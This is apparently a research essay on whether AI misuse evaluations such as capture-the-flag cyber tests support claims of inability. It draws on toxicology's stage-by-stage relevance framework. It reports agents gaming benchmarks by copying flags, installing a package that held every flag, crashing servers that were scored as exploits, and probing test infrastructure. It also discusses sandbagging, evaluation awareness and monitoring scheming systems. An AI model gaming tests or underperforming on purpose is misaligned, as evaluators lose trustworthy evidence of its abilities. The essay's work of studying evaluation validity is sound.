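The template by Goemans and colleagues makes an inability argument. It starts with the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, divides this into claims about particular risk models, and replaces each with a claim about proxy tasks. For the technical non-expert, the proxy tasks are one set on finding vulnerabilities and another on exploiting them. Both sets consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of characters called a flag.

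The template treats the proxy tasks as adequate if a system's failure to reach the threshold on either set implies that the risk model is of no concern. This assumes that an attacker needs the system both to find a vulnerability and to exploit it. But an attacker who already knows of a suitable vulnerability doesn't need the system to find one. Failure on the finding tasks therefore wouldn't rule out harm from this attacker, though failure on the exploitation tasks still might.

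Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *Declare and Justify* that success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, and that an unanticipated alternative path would break the argument. They think evaluators might be able to justify this assumption for human misuse if they understood the possible attacks as well as the attackers did. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, because these systems might find routes no human would think of. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify assumptions like this one, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

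Necessity is a stronger requirement than correlation. Goemans and colleagues describe proxy tasks as ones on which performance correlates with the capability of interest, and they allow evaluators to defend a task as a strong predictor of real success. People who are good at chess puzzles tend to be good at chess, but some strong players are bad at puzzles. An inability claim has to rule out the possibility that the system under test is like those players, failing the proxy task despite having the real capability. A correlation across many systems doesn't rule that out.

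Goemans and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their template lists "defeaters", or reasons the evidence might not support a claim. For example, commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the system does badly on. The template treats novel kinds of attack separately, since nobody can list them in advance, and relies on monitoring after release to catch them. This is a reasonable response to unknown bypasses, but it means the tests alone don't establish inability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped write the template, calls it a proof of concept.

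### Testing one stage or simulating the sequence

In its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of test that suit different claims. One, the bottleneck assessment, tests for a specific capability that experts believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. For example, if experts think novices would struggle with laboratory work, evaluators test whether the AI system enables novices to do it. If it doesn't, the obstacle remains, which supports an inability claim. Otherwise, developers may add safeguards or investigate further.

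A threat simulation assessment covers a substantial part of the pathway. For example, novices might attempt a safe version of a core sequence of steps, some with the AI system and some without, so that evaluators can compare their success rates. This comparison supports an uplift claim even if evaluators don't know beforehand which stage is the bottleneck.

Bottleneck assessments fail if the experts choose the wrong stage. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can't come up with ideas for new biological threats but helps in other ways that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine two systems, using one to generate ideas and the other to work out the details. An evaluator who examined the systems separately could wrongly conclude that neither was dangerous, because each would fail one of the tests.

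Simulations have a different weakness: setting up a good experiment removes obstacles. The organisers tell participants what to do and provide a laboratory and materials. Real attackers would have to manage all of this themselves. If the AI system makes no difference to those obstacles, and they don't interact with the stages in the simulation, they cancel out of the ratio, though they still reduce the number of attacks that would succeed. If the system does help with them, the simulation misses part of its effect.

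### Later refinements

Later work has tried to avoid relying on one imagined route. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, looks for bottlenecks across a "basket" of representative attack chains. It also uses experts' estimates of how much each phase cost in past attacks. However, it defines a bottleneck as a stage that presents significant hurdles to the attacker. Such a stage may be a good place to concentrate defences, but attackers may have an easy way round it, and an inability claim needs a stage they can't avoid.

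Another proposal is to measure how similar a proxy task is to the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests an index of task similarity and a minimum standard of prediction, such as an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, before researchers extend their findings to less similar tasks. R² measures how much of the variation in results a prediction accounts for, so a proxy could meet this standard and leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. That might be enough to estimate average uplift, but it would not show that success at the proxy is necessary.

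Google DeepMind has also made an inability argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The argument concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, but it has the same structure as a misuse argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) explains that the company claimed a system would need both stealth and situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm by scheming. The company then used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini lacked sufficient ability in at least one of them, which would be enough to rule out such harm if both are necessary.

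The argument has less support than its two branches suggest if the same kind of error could affect the tests of both. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case that inherits this argument but relies mainly on controls, and concludes that many of the objections would defeat an inability argument on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Evaluators have better ways of choosing and checking stages than they did in 2024, but they still can't treat a model's failure on a test as proof of inability.

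### Recording each stage on both sides

Once the evaluator knows which stages the claim depends on, they can use the same fields to describe each stage in the test and in the real attack. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Reynolds designed them to check whether one study's conclusion can serve as a premise for the next, but they also work for single stages if the starting condition is recorded under "conditions" and the stage's result under "outcome".

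Here is an invented record for taking over an employee's computer:

| Field | Test | Real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of the AI system with fixed tools, used by a volunteer | The same system with any tools an intruder adds |
| Population | Attempts by volunteers with modest skills on computers the evaluators built | Attempts by intruders with similar skills on computers they choose |
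| Conditions | Starts outside the network; eight hours; nobody watching | Starts outside the network; weeks; security staff may be watching |
| Outcome | Control of the computer at any point | Control that lasts long enough to reach the customer records |
| Period | One week in March, before release | The year after release, including any updates |

Reynolds treats the population as a rule for deciding which cases count, and a broad label isn't enough. In his example, a benchmark and a law firm may both deal with "legal tasks", but the benchmark may supply all the relevant texts while the firm's lawyers have to find the current law themselves. "Taking over a computer" can hide a similar difference between computers that evaluators built and computers that intruders choose.

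The record also separates the AI model from the whole system that people use. In the table, the object changes if an intruder adds better tools, even though the model stays the same. The period covers the system's version as well as the date, so an update is another difference to consider.

A difference in the table isn't necessarily a problem. For example, an extra week may not help someone who has run out of ideas after an hour. The evaluator can use the record to see where to look, and a blank in the right-hand column means they don't yet know enough about the real attack to make the comparison.

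### How finely to divide the pathway

Stages that are too broad hide important differences. For example, if the test had no security staff, an evaluator who treated "breaking in and stealing the records" as one stage would have to doubt all of it. Splitting the stage at the moment of takeover lets the evaluator judge the break-in and the theft separately.

Dividing the pathway into more stages gives the evaluator more assumptions to justify. If they are 95% confident that each of 5 stages is the same in the test and in reality, and the judgements are independent, they should be only 77% confident that all 5 are the same. With 20 stages, the figure falls to 36%. Someone who makes one judgement about the whole pathway may be making the same 20 assumptions without noticing, so broad stages are not necessarily safer. But an evaluator who uses 20 stages has to support 20 judgements, and may be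 tempted to guess at most of them.

Testing small stages separately can also miss what happens between them. Goemans and colleagues list this as a possible defeater, because scores on separate tasks may not add up to the capability an attacker needs in practice. A system might do well at each stage when evaluators give it a clean start, but fail when it has to continue from its own untidy work.

A sensible rule is to split a stage only if its parts would need different evidence or if the AI system helps with one part and not the other. Evaluators may have to revise the division as they learn more. Reynolds considers his five fields a minimum and allows researchers to add detail when a comparison needs it. Evaluators should record such changes, particularly those made after seeing the results, because redrawing the stages could move a failure into one that the claim doesn't depend on.

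### Checking how the system passed

The record describes what the evaluators meant to test. They also need to find out what the system did, because it may have passed a stage in a way that no real attacker could. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that a pass-or-fail score discards this information. An AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions using tools, may take thousands of steps on one task. Its log records its instructions, actions and their effects, and final answer.

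To apply process tracing to the test itself, the evaluator finds the point in the log where the system reached the stage's result, works backwards to see how it got there, and asks whether an attacker would have had the same opportunity. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), which uses Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, as an example, recommends deciding on the purpose of the analysis first. In this comparison, the purpose is to check whether the system got through each stage by a realistic route.

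Some of the routes researchers have found are plainly unrealistic. *CTFusion* (2026) compares two versions of an AI agent on a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. The original solved 12.59% of them, while the version with web access solved 24.07%. The execution logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it found and used a published solution. One agent installed a software package that contained every flag in the benchmark.

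A company's customer records don't have a flag that an intruder can look up, so the copied flags aren't evidence of an ability to break in. The eight published solutions are harder to judge, because real attackers also read about known vulnerabilities. Using a published explanation may be realistic if the claim is about old flaws in common software, but not if it is about unreported flaws.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found another kind of shortcut in its own tests. Agents were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server, but some crashed the server by overloading it, and the automated scoring counted this as a success. A log of such a crash can support the claim that an agent could take a service offline, because the crash is itself the harm, but not the claim that it could steal records.

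Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that "a win is a win", since finding an unexpected shortcut also takes skill. They reply that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so evaluators need to know whether the agent would still succeed if the setting changed. This is right for shortcuts that exist only in the test, but an unexpected route that also exists in reality may be a bypass that the evaluators missed.

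It isn't clear how often shortcuts affect results. CAISI classified at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs as successful cheating. It identified three cases of GPT-5 solving a challenge with an online answer, one case of o3 doing so, and none for the other models it tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in an AISI study attempted prohibited actions or other shortcuts. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) counts both successful and failed attempts, including attempts to probe the test's infrastructure.

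These counts measure different things. Attempts matter to someone studying whether AI systems follow rules, but a failed attempt doesn't inflate the score. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend checking first whether the behaviour occurred in successful or failed runs.

Overall scores don't show which particular solutions were genuine. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites CTFusion's finding that agents solved 14.4% of challenges in a reused benchmark but only 6.3% in live competitions. Agents may have memorised some of the older solutions, or the live challenges may have been harder.

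Memorisation is also harder to spot in a log than a web search is. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) suggests looking for correct answers that appear without a realistic path to them, especially when the task should take several steps. Comments that exactly match those in the reference solution are another sign.

If a system copied an answer, the evaluator should treat the result for that stage as missing rather than as a failure, because the system might have solved the problem if it had tried. The evaluator can then block the shortcut and run the test again. In CTFusion, the ordinary agent using GPT-4.1 solved 14.44% of challenges within three attempts, and a "no-cheat" version solved 9.44%. The lower figure is a better guide to what the agent could do without such shortcuts.

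Shortcuts mainly threaten claims of ability and uplift, while claims of inability are more vulnerable to broken tests, which can make a capable system fail. Kirgis and colleagues examined 50 tasks in a benchmark for airline customer service and found problems in 25, including inconsistent policies, ambiguous instructions, and database or grading errors. When they removed those tasks, 13 agents' average rate of success on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

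The same thing can happen in security tests. Kirgis and colleagues describe one cyber evaluation in which researchers improved performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. In another, AISI found that refusals were making models look less capable than they were. A real attacker could install the packages and might find a way around the refusals, so the tests were harder than reality and can't support a claim that a model lacks an ability.

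Reading every log by hand is rarely practical, and AI systems are imperfect substitutes. In the airline study, GPT-5 found 92% of the tasks the researchers had judged faulty, but only 66% of the tasks it flagged were among them. The researchers and a team of human reviewers at Amazon also disagreed with each other on 9 of the 50 tasks. An evaluator can use an AI system to narrow the search, but a person should check the runs that decide whether a stage counts as passed, including some the system did not flag.

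## Deciding which stages can be assumed shared

After describing each stage in the test and in the real attack, the evaluator can decide which stages to treat as shared. The two settings only need to match in ways that affect the claim being made. For example, if the claim is that an AI system can take over computers running a certain program, the program must behave the same way in a company as it did in the test, but the company's computers can hold different files.

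### What has to match

Khosrowi distinguishes three levels of difference that can serve as a checklist for each stage: the causal links, their strength, and how common the relevant conditions are. It makes sense to check them in that order, because reweighting for the conditions works only if the links and their strength already match.

Suppose the stage is staying unnoticed while copying customer records out of a network. If the test network has no security staff, it lacks the link between time spent inside and discovery that exists in a company. Khosrowi also counts differences in the form of a relationship at this level. For example, the risk of discovery might grow steadily by the hour in one network but jump in another when the intruder opens the database.

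If the test network and the company network both have security staff, the evaluator can ask how alert they are. Suppose the staff's chance of noticing an intruder is 2% per hour in the test and 10% per hour in the company. An intruder who needs ten hours then has an 82% chance of staying unnoticed in the test and a 35% chance in the company.

Even if the hourly risk of detection is 2% in both the test and a real intrusion, real intruders might need 20 hours because they have more records to copy, which would lower their chance of going undetected to 67%. This difference is the easiest to correct, since the evaluator can put the real number of hours into the same calculation. Correcting the hourly risk would require evidence from companies. If the test had no security staff, the evaluator would need a new test or evidence from outside it.

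### Five grounds for calling a stage shared

The simplest reason to assume a stage is shared is that the test and the real attack use the same artefact, such as the same version of a program with the same settings. An evaluator can check this by comparing the files, without observing an attack.

This reason for assuming a stage is shared fails when the artefact's behaviour depends on its surroundings. Toxicologists have a similar problem with human cells, which they increasingly use in place of animals. *Refinement of a workflow for human relevance assessment of adverse outcome pathways* (van den Brand and Meerman, 2025) points out that a test on human cells isn't automatically relevant to people. Some tests, for example, need cells that can still metabolize chemicals. Similarly, testing a genuine copy of a company's program may be misleading if the company runs it behind a firewall and the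 test doesn't.

The same physical or logical rule can hold in an evaluation and in the real world even if the two have no objects in common. For example, there are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, whether the network is simulated or belongs to a bank. But people don't choose passwords at random, and some write them down, so an evaluator who gets the arithmetic right can still misjudge how long it takes to get in.

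Biological regularities have more exceptions, but they can still support a comparison if those exceptions are known. Meek, Boobis and colleagues (2013), in *New developments in the evolution and application of the WHO/IPCS framework*, note that the later steps by which a chemical causes harm usually depend less on which chemical it is. For instance, when a chemical kills cells in a tissue, other cells may multiply to replace them. Toxicologists generally start by assuming that a chemical affects the same organ in animals and people. Meek and colleagues warn that this assumption is often wrong for carcinogens that react with DNA, and for other effects that depend on metabolism, because metabolism varies between species and tissues.

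Another reason to assume a stage is shared is that test results have matched real-world results at that stage before. For example, an evaluator might find that professional testers took about as long to get into simulated networks as into the networks of companies that had hired them to try. LaFollette and Shanks's objection also applies here, since past agreement is useful only if the earlier cases were representative. A new AI system may get through the stage in a way that no professional tester did.

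A record also has to be long to support much confidence. If test and reality agreed in ten out of ten earlier cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. To be 95% confident that they agree at least 95% of the time, an evaluator would need 59 agreements in a row from independent and representative cases, which few stages of a misuse pathway are likely to have.

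Evaluators can also ask experts whether a stage works the same way in both settings. Khosrowi gives the example of free insecticide-treated bed nets for preventing malaria. The nets work only if people install them properly, and some people may use them for fishing instead. Before handing out nets in a new region, researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes. They can't observe how people there will use the nets, but they can ask residents and experts who know the region.

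Khosrowi acknowledges that such answers can be unreliable, because people can be overconfident about what they will do, have reasons to mislead the researcher, or be asked about effects they cannot anticipate. He recommends combining several sources and methods, and asking people about other people's behaviour as well as their own. In AI evaluation, a specialist whose employer wants to release the system has a conflict of interest. Several independent specialists may also share a blind spot if none has seen an intruder use a system like the new one. Specialists may also disagree. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* reports that biosecurity experts disagree about the size of the risk from AI. When specialists disagree about a stage, the evaluator should treat it as in doubt and not settle the question by majority vote.

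The last ground applies when the settings differ but the evaluator knows which is easier. The test then gives a bound, as when a system fails to exploit a program even with its source code. Barnett and Thiergart suggest deliberately giving evaluators this kind of advantage. Evaluators could work with a version of the system that has no safety training and train it further, while the public gets only monitored access.

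A test result doesn't bound real-world performance if the test is easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others. Access to the source code makes the test easier, but an eight-hour limit makes it harder, and the evaluator may not know which effect is larger. A change meant to help the system can also make it perform worse. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that could solve physics problems either by deriving an exact answer or by running a simulation. If evaluators train it only on exact derivations, it will try simulations less often, and it may do worse if it was better at simulations.

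A bound on attackers' success rate doesn't bound uplift either. In the earlier reweighting example, attackers succeeded less often against the real mix of defences than in the test, but the AI system raised their chances by more.

### When no difference is known

Sometimes an evaluator has none of these grounds and can say only that they know of no relevant difference. This is simple induction applied to one stage instead of the whole test, and it has the same flaw, because the less an evaluator knows, the more easily they can say this.

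Looking for a difference and not finding one can be evidence that a stage is shared, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a difference. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a stage differs in some way that matters, and asks people who investigate break-ins to look for such a difference. If they would find an existing difference 80% of the time and they find nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 17%. If the evaluator had only thought about it for a few minutes, with a 10% chance of spotting the difference, the chance that one exists would still be about 47%. The evaluator should therefore record who looked, what they examined and what they could have missed.

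A comparison also needs a default for when there is too little evidence to tell whether a stage is shared. In toxicology, assessors usually assume that a harmful effect in animals is relevant to people unless they have evidence of a difference between the species that would prevent the effect in people. *Science and policy on endocrine disrupters must not be mixed*, a reply to a group of toxicology journal editors, defends this default, arguing that the opposite one would be unworkable and would undermine the point of animal testing.

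This default is meant to settle who has to produce evidence, although it may look like simple induction. Meek and colleagues say that an analysis should start with an unequivocal observed effect, so the default applies only when a chemical has harmed rats. Assessors can't use it to infer from a lack of harm in rats that a chemical is safe for people.

A similar rule for AI would treat a system's success at a stage as relevant to real attacks unless the developer could show otherwise. If the system failed, the developer would have to justify treating the stage as shared before using the failure to argue for safety. This burden seems fair because developers know their systems best and want permission to release them.

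Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and outside experts to review them. They would allow secrecy where publication might alert attackers to new methods. If nobody can justify the assumptions behind a test, they would still run the test because the result may be informative, but they would not let the developer cite that result as evidence that the system is safe.

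Nobody can prove that no relevant difference exists, so a rule that demanded proof would block every system. A more reasonable standard would require one of the five grounds and a documented search for anything that would defeat it. Even then, the rule only determines who must do the work, so if a stage counts as relevant merely because the developer produced no evidence, the evaluator should still describe it as in doubt.

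### How toxicologists compare stage by stage

Toxicologists have a framework for this kind of comparison. The International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), part of the World Health Organization, developed it to decide whether harm in animals is relevant to people. It divides the path from exposure to harm into "key events", which are observable steps that are necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, for the outcome. The whole series is called the chemical's "mode of action".

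As van den Brand and Meerman set them out, the framework has three main questions, which assessors take in order:

1. Is there enough evidence to establish the mode of action in animals?
2. Can they reasonably exclude its relevance to people because of fundamental differences in kind in the key events?
3. If not, can they reasonably exclude it because of differences in amount, such as how much of a toxic product the body makes or how strongly tissue responds to it?

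Assessors answer the first question before they compare species, just as an AI evaluator should find out how a system passed a test before asking whether the result carries over. Dose and timing provide much of the evidence. If an event appears only after the harm, or only at higher doses than the harm does, it can't be part of the cause. *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors*, which covers two EU regulations, gives an example in which a hormone rises within 28 days at a daily dose of 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Tumours appear only at 90 milligrams or more, in animals studied for two years, which is consistent with the hormone contributing to them. Similarly, if the log of an AI test shows that the system copied the answer before it had exploited anything, an exploit can't explain how it got the answer.

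The second question corresponds roughly to Khosrowi's causal links, and the third to the strength of those links and the conditions they depend on. Both are about whether assessors can rule out the animal result's relevance, so the burden of proof stays on anyone who wants to dismiss it.

Assessors record the comparison in a concordance table, which sets out the evidence from animals and people for each key event. Meek and colleagues give one for cacodylic acid, an arsenic compound that causes bladder tumours in rats. Here it is in simplified wording:

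| Key event | Rats | People | Difference in amount | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The compound becomes a highly toxic metabolite in urine | Yes, at levels that would kill cells | Plausible; little evidence for this compound, but the metabolite appears after exposure to inorganic arsenic | Less of it forms in people | Considerable evidence in animals, limited in people |
| The metabolite kills cells lining the bladder | Yes | Seen in cultured human cells; possible in the body if enough metabolite forms | Rat and human cells respond about equally, but the compound enters them differently | Considerable, consistent evidence |
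| Cells multiply to replace those that died | Yes | No evidence, but possible if enough cells keep dying | No entry | Considerable evidence in animals, with some inconsistencies |
| Tumours develop | Yes | No population studies; would require high enough exposure | No entry | Strong evidence in rats, weak in people |

An assessor could reasonably treat the killing of bladder cells as shared, because human and rat cells respond about equally to the metabolite. The preceding stage is doubtful, since people may never form enough of the metabolite to cause damage. There is no human evidence for the multiplication of cells, but it is consistent with how tissue generally responds to injury. Meek and colleagues conclude that the mode of action is plausible in people if enough of the metabolite is present in their urine. This conclusion is more useful than an overall verdict on whether rats resemble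 people, because researchers can use it to decide what to measure next.

The table also shows where evidence is missing. *Mapping Adverse Outcome Pathways for Kidney Injury* contains a similar table for adefovir, an antiviral drug, with columns for laboratory cells, animals and people. One of the key events is damage to mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The evidence for this comes from cultured cells and a patient with HIV. The animal entry is "n/a", which helps readers avoid assuming that animals suffer the same damage. The human evidence is also weaker than a filled-in entry suggests, because the patient was taking other antivirals.

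Assessors need much more than a suspicion that people differ from test animals to exclude a mode of action. *Procedural application of mode-of-action and human relevance analysis* (Frank and Meek, 2024) examines styrene, an industrial chemical that causes lung tumours in some strains of mice. The hypothesis is that the enzyme Cyp2F2 turns styrene into something toxic in the airways. Rats don't have this enzyme there, and they didn't develop the tumours. Removing the enzyme's gene from mice eliminated almost all of styrene's toxic effects.

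The evidence still has a gap, because the mice without the gene came from a strain that doesn't develop these tumours anyway, so the experiment tested only the earlier key events. Frank and Meek conclude that the mode of action is unlikely in people, mainly because human airways have a different capacity to metabolize styrene and because it isn't clear that the early signs of disease mean the same thing in both species. Meek and colleagues say that assessors can rarely exclude relevance to people because of a difference in kind, and very rarely because of a difference in amount.

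Van den Brand and Meerman support the framework's questions but say that assessors lack systematic guidance on how to answer them. In their workflow, assessors judge whether each event, and each link between events, is likely to occur in people. The links matter for AI as well, because a system may complete two stages separately but be unable to use the result of the first to begin the second.

AI misuse differs from the styrene case because an intruder who can't get through one stage may look for a way around it, whereas styrene can't adapt when the enzyme Cyp2F2 is missing. An AI evaluator can use the same questions and table, but needs a separate argument that each stage is necessary.

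### Measuring similarity with a number

The task-similarity index in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* is a numerical alternative to comparing stages. In the paper's example, experts rate each task on 18 features. These include the expertise it requires, how much biology or programming it involves, what tools it needs, and how easily others could detect it. A formula combines the ratings into a similarity score, S. A second formula converts the score into the probability that the proxy is valid:

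P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

The paper's formula gives a biosecurity proxy with a similarity score of 0.78 an 88% chance of being valid. The coefficients, β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, are assumptions used for illustration, not estimates from data. With these values, even a proxy with a similarity score of zero would have a 68% chance of being valid. The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling all the feature weights halves it, although neither task has changed.

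The standard for validity is also unclear, because the main text sets a threshold of R² above 0.25 out of sample (on cases that researchers did not use to build the prediction), while the appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25. In a simple linear prediction, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.25 means an R² of only about 0.06. Correlation can also hide a consistent error. If uplift on the dangerous task were always twice the uplift on the proxy, the correlation would be perfect, but using the proxy's uplift as the estimate would always understate the danger.

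Checking the method directly requires measuring uplift on both the proxy and the target task. Researchers can do this for safe targets, but for the most dangerous ones they would have to run the experiment that the proxy was supposed to replace. If they validate the index only on safe targets, they must also assume that similarity relates to validity in the same way for dangerous tasks.

A single score also doesn't show where the proxy and target differ. In the biosecurity example, their ratings are within 0.2 of each other on the first 14 features but differ by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four that concern risk. Detectability, for instance, is rated 0.9 for the proxy and 0.3 for the target. An evaluator comparing stages would want to know whether and where detection could interrupt the pathway, but can't learn this from the score of 0.78.

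The ratings could still help evaluators find differences. If several experts rate the tasks independently, features with large gaps or strong disagreement deserve attention. Evaluators could also use the score to choose among possible proxies. But they would face the problem Khosrowi describes for proxy variables in economics. Researchers who can measure features that tend to accompany a causal mechanism still need to know that the two occur together in the target as they do in the study.

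### Differences that affect every stage

An evaluator may have good grounds for treating every stage as shared and still miss a difference that affects them all. The most troublesome is evaluation awareness, in which an AI system recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. It may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Even if a simulated network matched a company's network exactly, a system's failure on it would be poor evidence of inability if the system was sandbagging.

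Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a system isn't sandbagging. The evaluator can argue that the system lacks the ability to sandbag, monitor it for signs of the intention, or train it in a way that prevents sandbagging. The argument from inability becomes circular if the evaluator is testing the abilities that sandbagging requires, because trusting the result means assuming that the system lacks them. Inability arguments that rely on tests of situational awareness, like the one Google DeepMind made about Gemini 2.5 Pro, face this problem.

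Monitoring is more promising if the system has to work out its plan in text that people can read. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that monitoring would be impossible if the system could do this reasoning without visible text.

The main proposal for making it hard for a system to feign inability is to train it on examples of excellent performance at tasks very similar to those in the test. This is easiest when the test consists of single questions. In a task with many steps, the system's own earlier actions may lead to situations unlike the training examples, and it might detect the change.

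In 2026, *Every Model Cheats* counted probes of test infrastructure, which give evaluators some reason to take the problem seriously. An agent that makes such a probe is responding to something that wouldn't exist in a real company, though it may not have recognized that it was in a test. One partial check is to run the same stage with and without obvious signs of a test, such as artificial file names. If the success rates differ, every stage is in doubt. Similar rates are inconclusive, because the system may have recognized both versions as tests or neither.

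When evaluators switch off a system's safeguards to measure what it can do, the results describe an attacker who has already got past them. Suppose an attack has four stages and the safeguards independently block half of all attempts at each. If attackers can't try again, their chance of completing the attack falls to a sixteenth of what it would be without safeguards. But if one trick disables the safeguards at every stage, an attacker who knows it has the same chance as if there were no safeguards, and an evaluator who corrected for each stage separately would underestimate that chance.

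The effort evaluators put into eliciting a system's best performance also affects every stage. Balesni and colleagues note that stronger elicitation often costs more and that the techniques improve quickly, so a test may understate what attackers could achieve a year later. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends deciding in advance which conditions to vary, including the user's experience with the system, its tools, its computing time and any further training.

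A new version of the system can change the results even if the test stays the same. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists results that Anthropic published in 2025 for a virus-reconstruction task. People scored 1.32 times as high with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as without AI help, 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives no sample size for this study, so the exact ratios deserve caution. But an evaluator who justified every stage of the comparison using Sonnet 3.7 would need to check it again for Opus 4.5.

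Attackers may also differ from volunteers in skill throughout the pathway. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes that research on people working with AI usually measures the average improvement among typical users, whereas misuse research focuses on the worst case among determined users. A skilled attacker might notice the system's mistakes at every stage, but might also need less help. The effect of skill could therefore go in either direction, so the evaluator can't use it to set a bound without knowing which kind of attacker the claim covers.

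These differences need their own rows at the top of the concordance table, marked as applying to the whole pathway. The evaluator has to justify each difference once, and if a justification fails, it fails for every stage.

### Where the justification can stop

Every claim that a stage is shared is an extrapolation. An evaluator might use a survey to support the claim that the test computer has the same software as most companies. They must then assume that the surveyed companies resemble the ones attackers would choose. Evidence for that assumption would come from past attacks, which may not resemble future ones. Someone can ask for further support at every step, so the evaluator needs a reason to stop providing it.

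Direct inspection is the strongest basis for assuming that a stage is shared. An evaluator can establish that two files are identical by comparing them, without a theory of similarity. But inspection covers only the objects that the evaluator can examine, and it seldom establishes how a person or an organization will behave.

General knowledge can support much more. Years of ordinary use provide evidence of how a widely used program handles its input, so an evaluator can rely on that behavior without having observed AI-assisted attacks. This avoids the extrapolator's circle. The knowledge may still not hold under new conditions, so the evaluator should ask what is new about how the AI system uses the program.

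Evaluators could also stop gathering evidence when more of it wouldn't change the decision. Meek and colleagues recommend that assessors and decision-makers agree at the start how much uncertainty they can accept. They can usually accept more uncertainty when choosing which chemicals to test next than when setting a legal standard. Likewise, an evaluator may need only modest evidence to recommend a further test, but much more to tell a company that it can remove a safeguard. This approach is sensible as long as the people who would benefit from a favourable answer don't set the standard alone.

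A default rule can settle an argument without removing the doubt behind it. When neither inspection nor general knowledge can justify an assumption, it is more honest to make the conclusion conditional on it. For example, an evaluator could conclude that a system would not help novices break into companies, provided that it was not sandbagging. Readers then know which assumption to challenge. A conclusion with several such conditions may be too weak to use, but it is better to learn that before the system's release than after.

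Small doubts about separate assumptions add up, just as they do for separate stages. With six independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

For the combined figure to reach 95%, each assumption would have to be about 99.1% likely to hold. The 74% is the probability that all the support the evaluator relies on is sound. It isn't the probability that the conclusion is true, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it fails.

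The assumptions may not be independent. If only one could fail at a time, the chance that all six hold would be 70%. If they always failed together, it would be 95%, but any failure would then invalidate the entire comparison. Evaluation awareness could cause such a failure.

Balesni and colleagues expect numerical risk estimates made with current methods to be badly calibrated, and the same caution applies to an evaluator's "95%". The calculation is more useful for comparing assumptions than for producing a final figure. Suppose the argument also needs a seventh, independent assumption, that the system was trying its best, and this is only 80% likely to hold. The overall chance falls to 59%. Raising one of the first six assumptions from 95% to 99% would increase it only to 61%, while raising the seventh from 80% to 95% would increase it to 70%.

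## Finding evidence about the real pathway

For each stage in doubt, the evaluator needs evidence about real attacks, and the kind that can help depends on whether anyone has yet used the AI system in one. Khosrowi distinguishes two kinds of extrapolation on this basis. In attributive extrapolation, researchers have observed both the suspected cause and the suspected effect in the target and want to know whether one produced the other. In predictive extrapolation, nobody has tried the intervention in the target, so researchers have observed neither and want to forecast what the intervention would do.

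The question about aflatoxin was attributive, because researchers had to decide whether the toxin had contributed to existing liver cancers. An evaluator testing an AI system before its release faces a predictive one.

### Bed nets that nobody has received

Khosrowi's example of free bed nets shows why prediction is harder. The mechanism has two links:

X → Z → Y

X is whether a household receives a net, Z is whether it hangs the net properly, and Y is malaria infection. In this invented example, 500 of a region's 1,000 households receive nets, and 400 of those hang them properly. The infection rate is 10% in homes with a properly hung net and 30% in all the others. Researchers can see the links from X to Z and from Z to Y in the data, because households that receive nets are more likely to have one hanging properly, and households with a properly hung net have less malaria.

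In a second region, nobody has ever had a net and 30% of people are infected. If residents used free nets as people did in the first region, the infection rate among recipients would fall to 14%, but if they used them all for fishing, it would stay at 30%. Current data from the second region are the same in both cases. A survey ten times as large would not help, because X and Z are zero for every household, so we cannot learn from the data how one affects the other.

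Handing out some nets in the second region to see what happens would lead back to the extrapolator's circle. Researchers could instead look at how residents responded to similar programmes in the past. Khosrowi replies that they would then have to assume the old and new programmes work through the same mechanism, which is about as hard to defend as the original assumption.

An unreleased AI system presents the same problem as the nets. No intruder has used it, so even a complete record of past intrusions can't show how often it would help someone take over an employee's computer. But unlike the data from the second region, the record can show how often a takeover leads to theft and how often attackers succeed without the system.

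### Which misuse questions are now attributive

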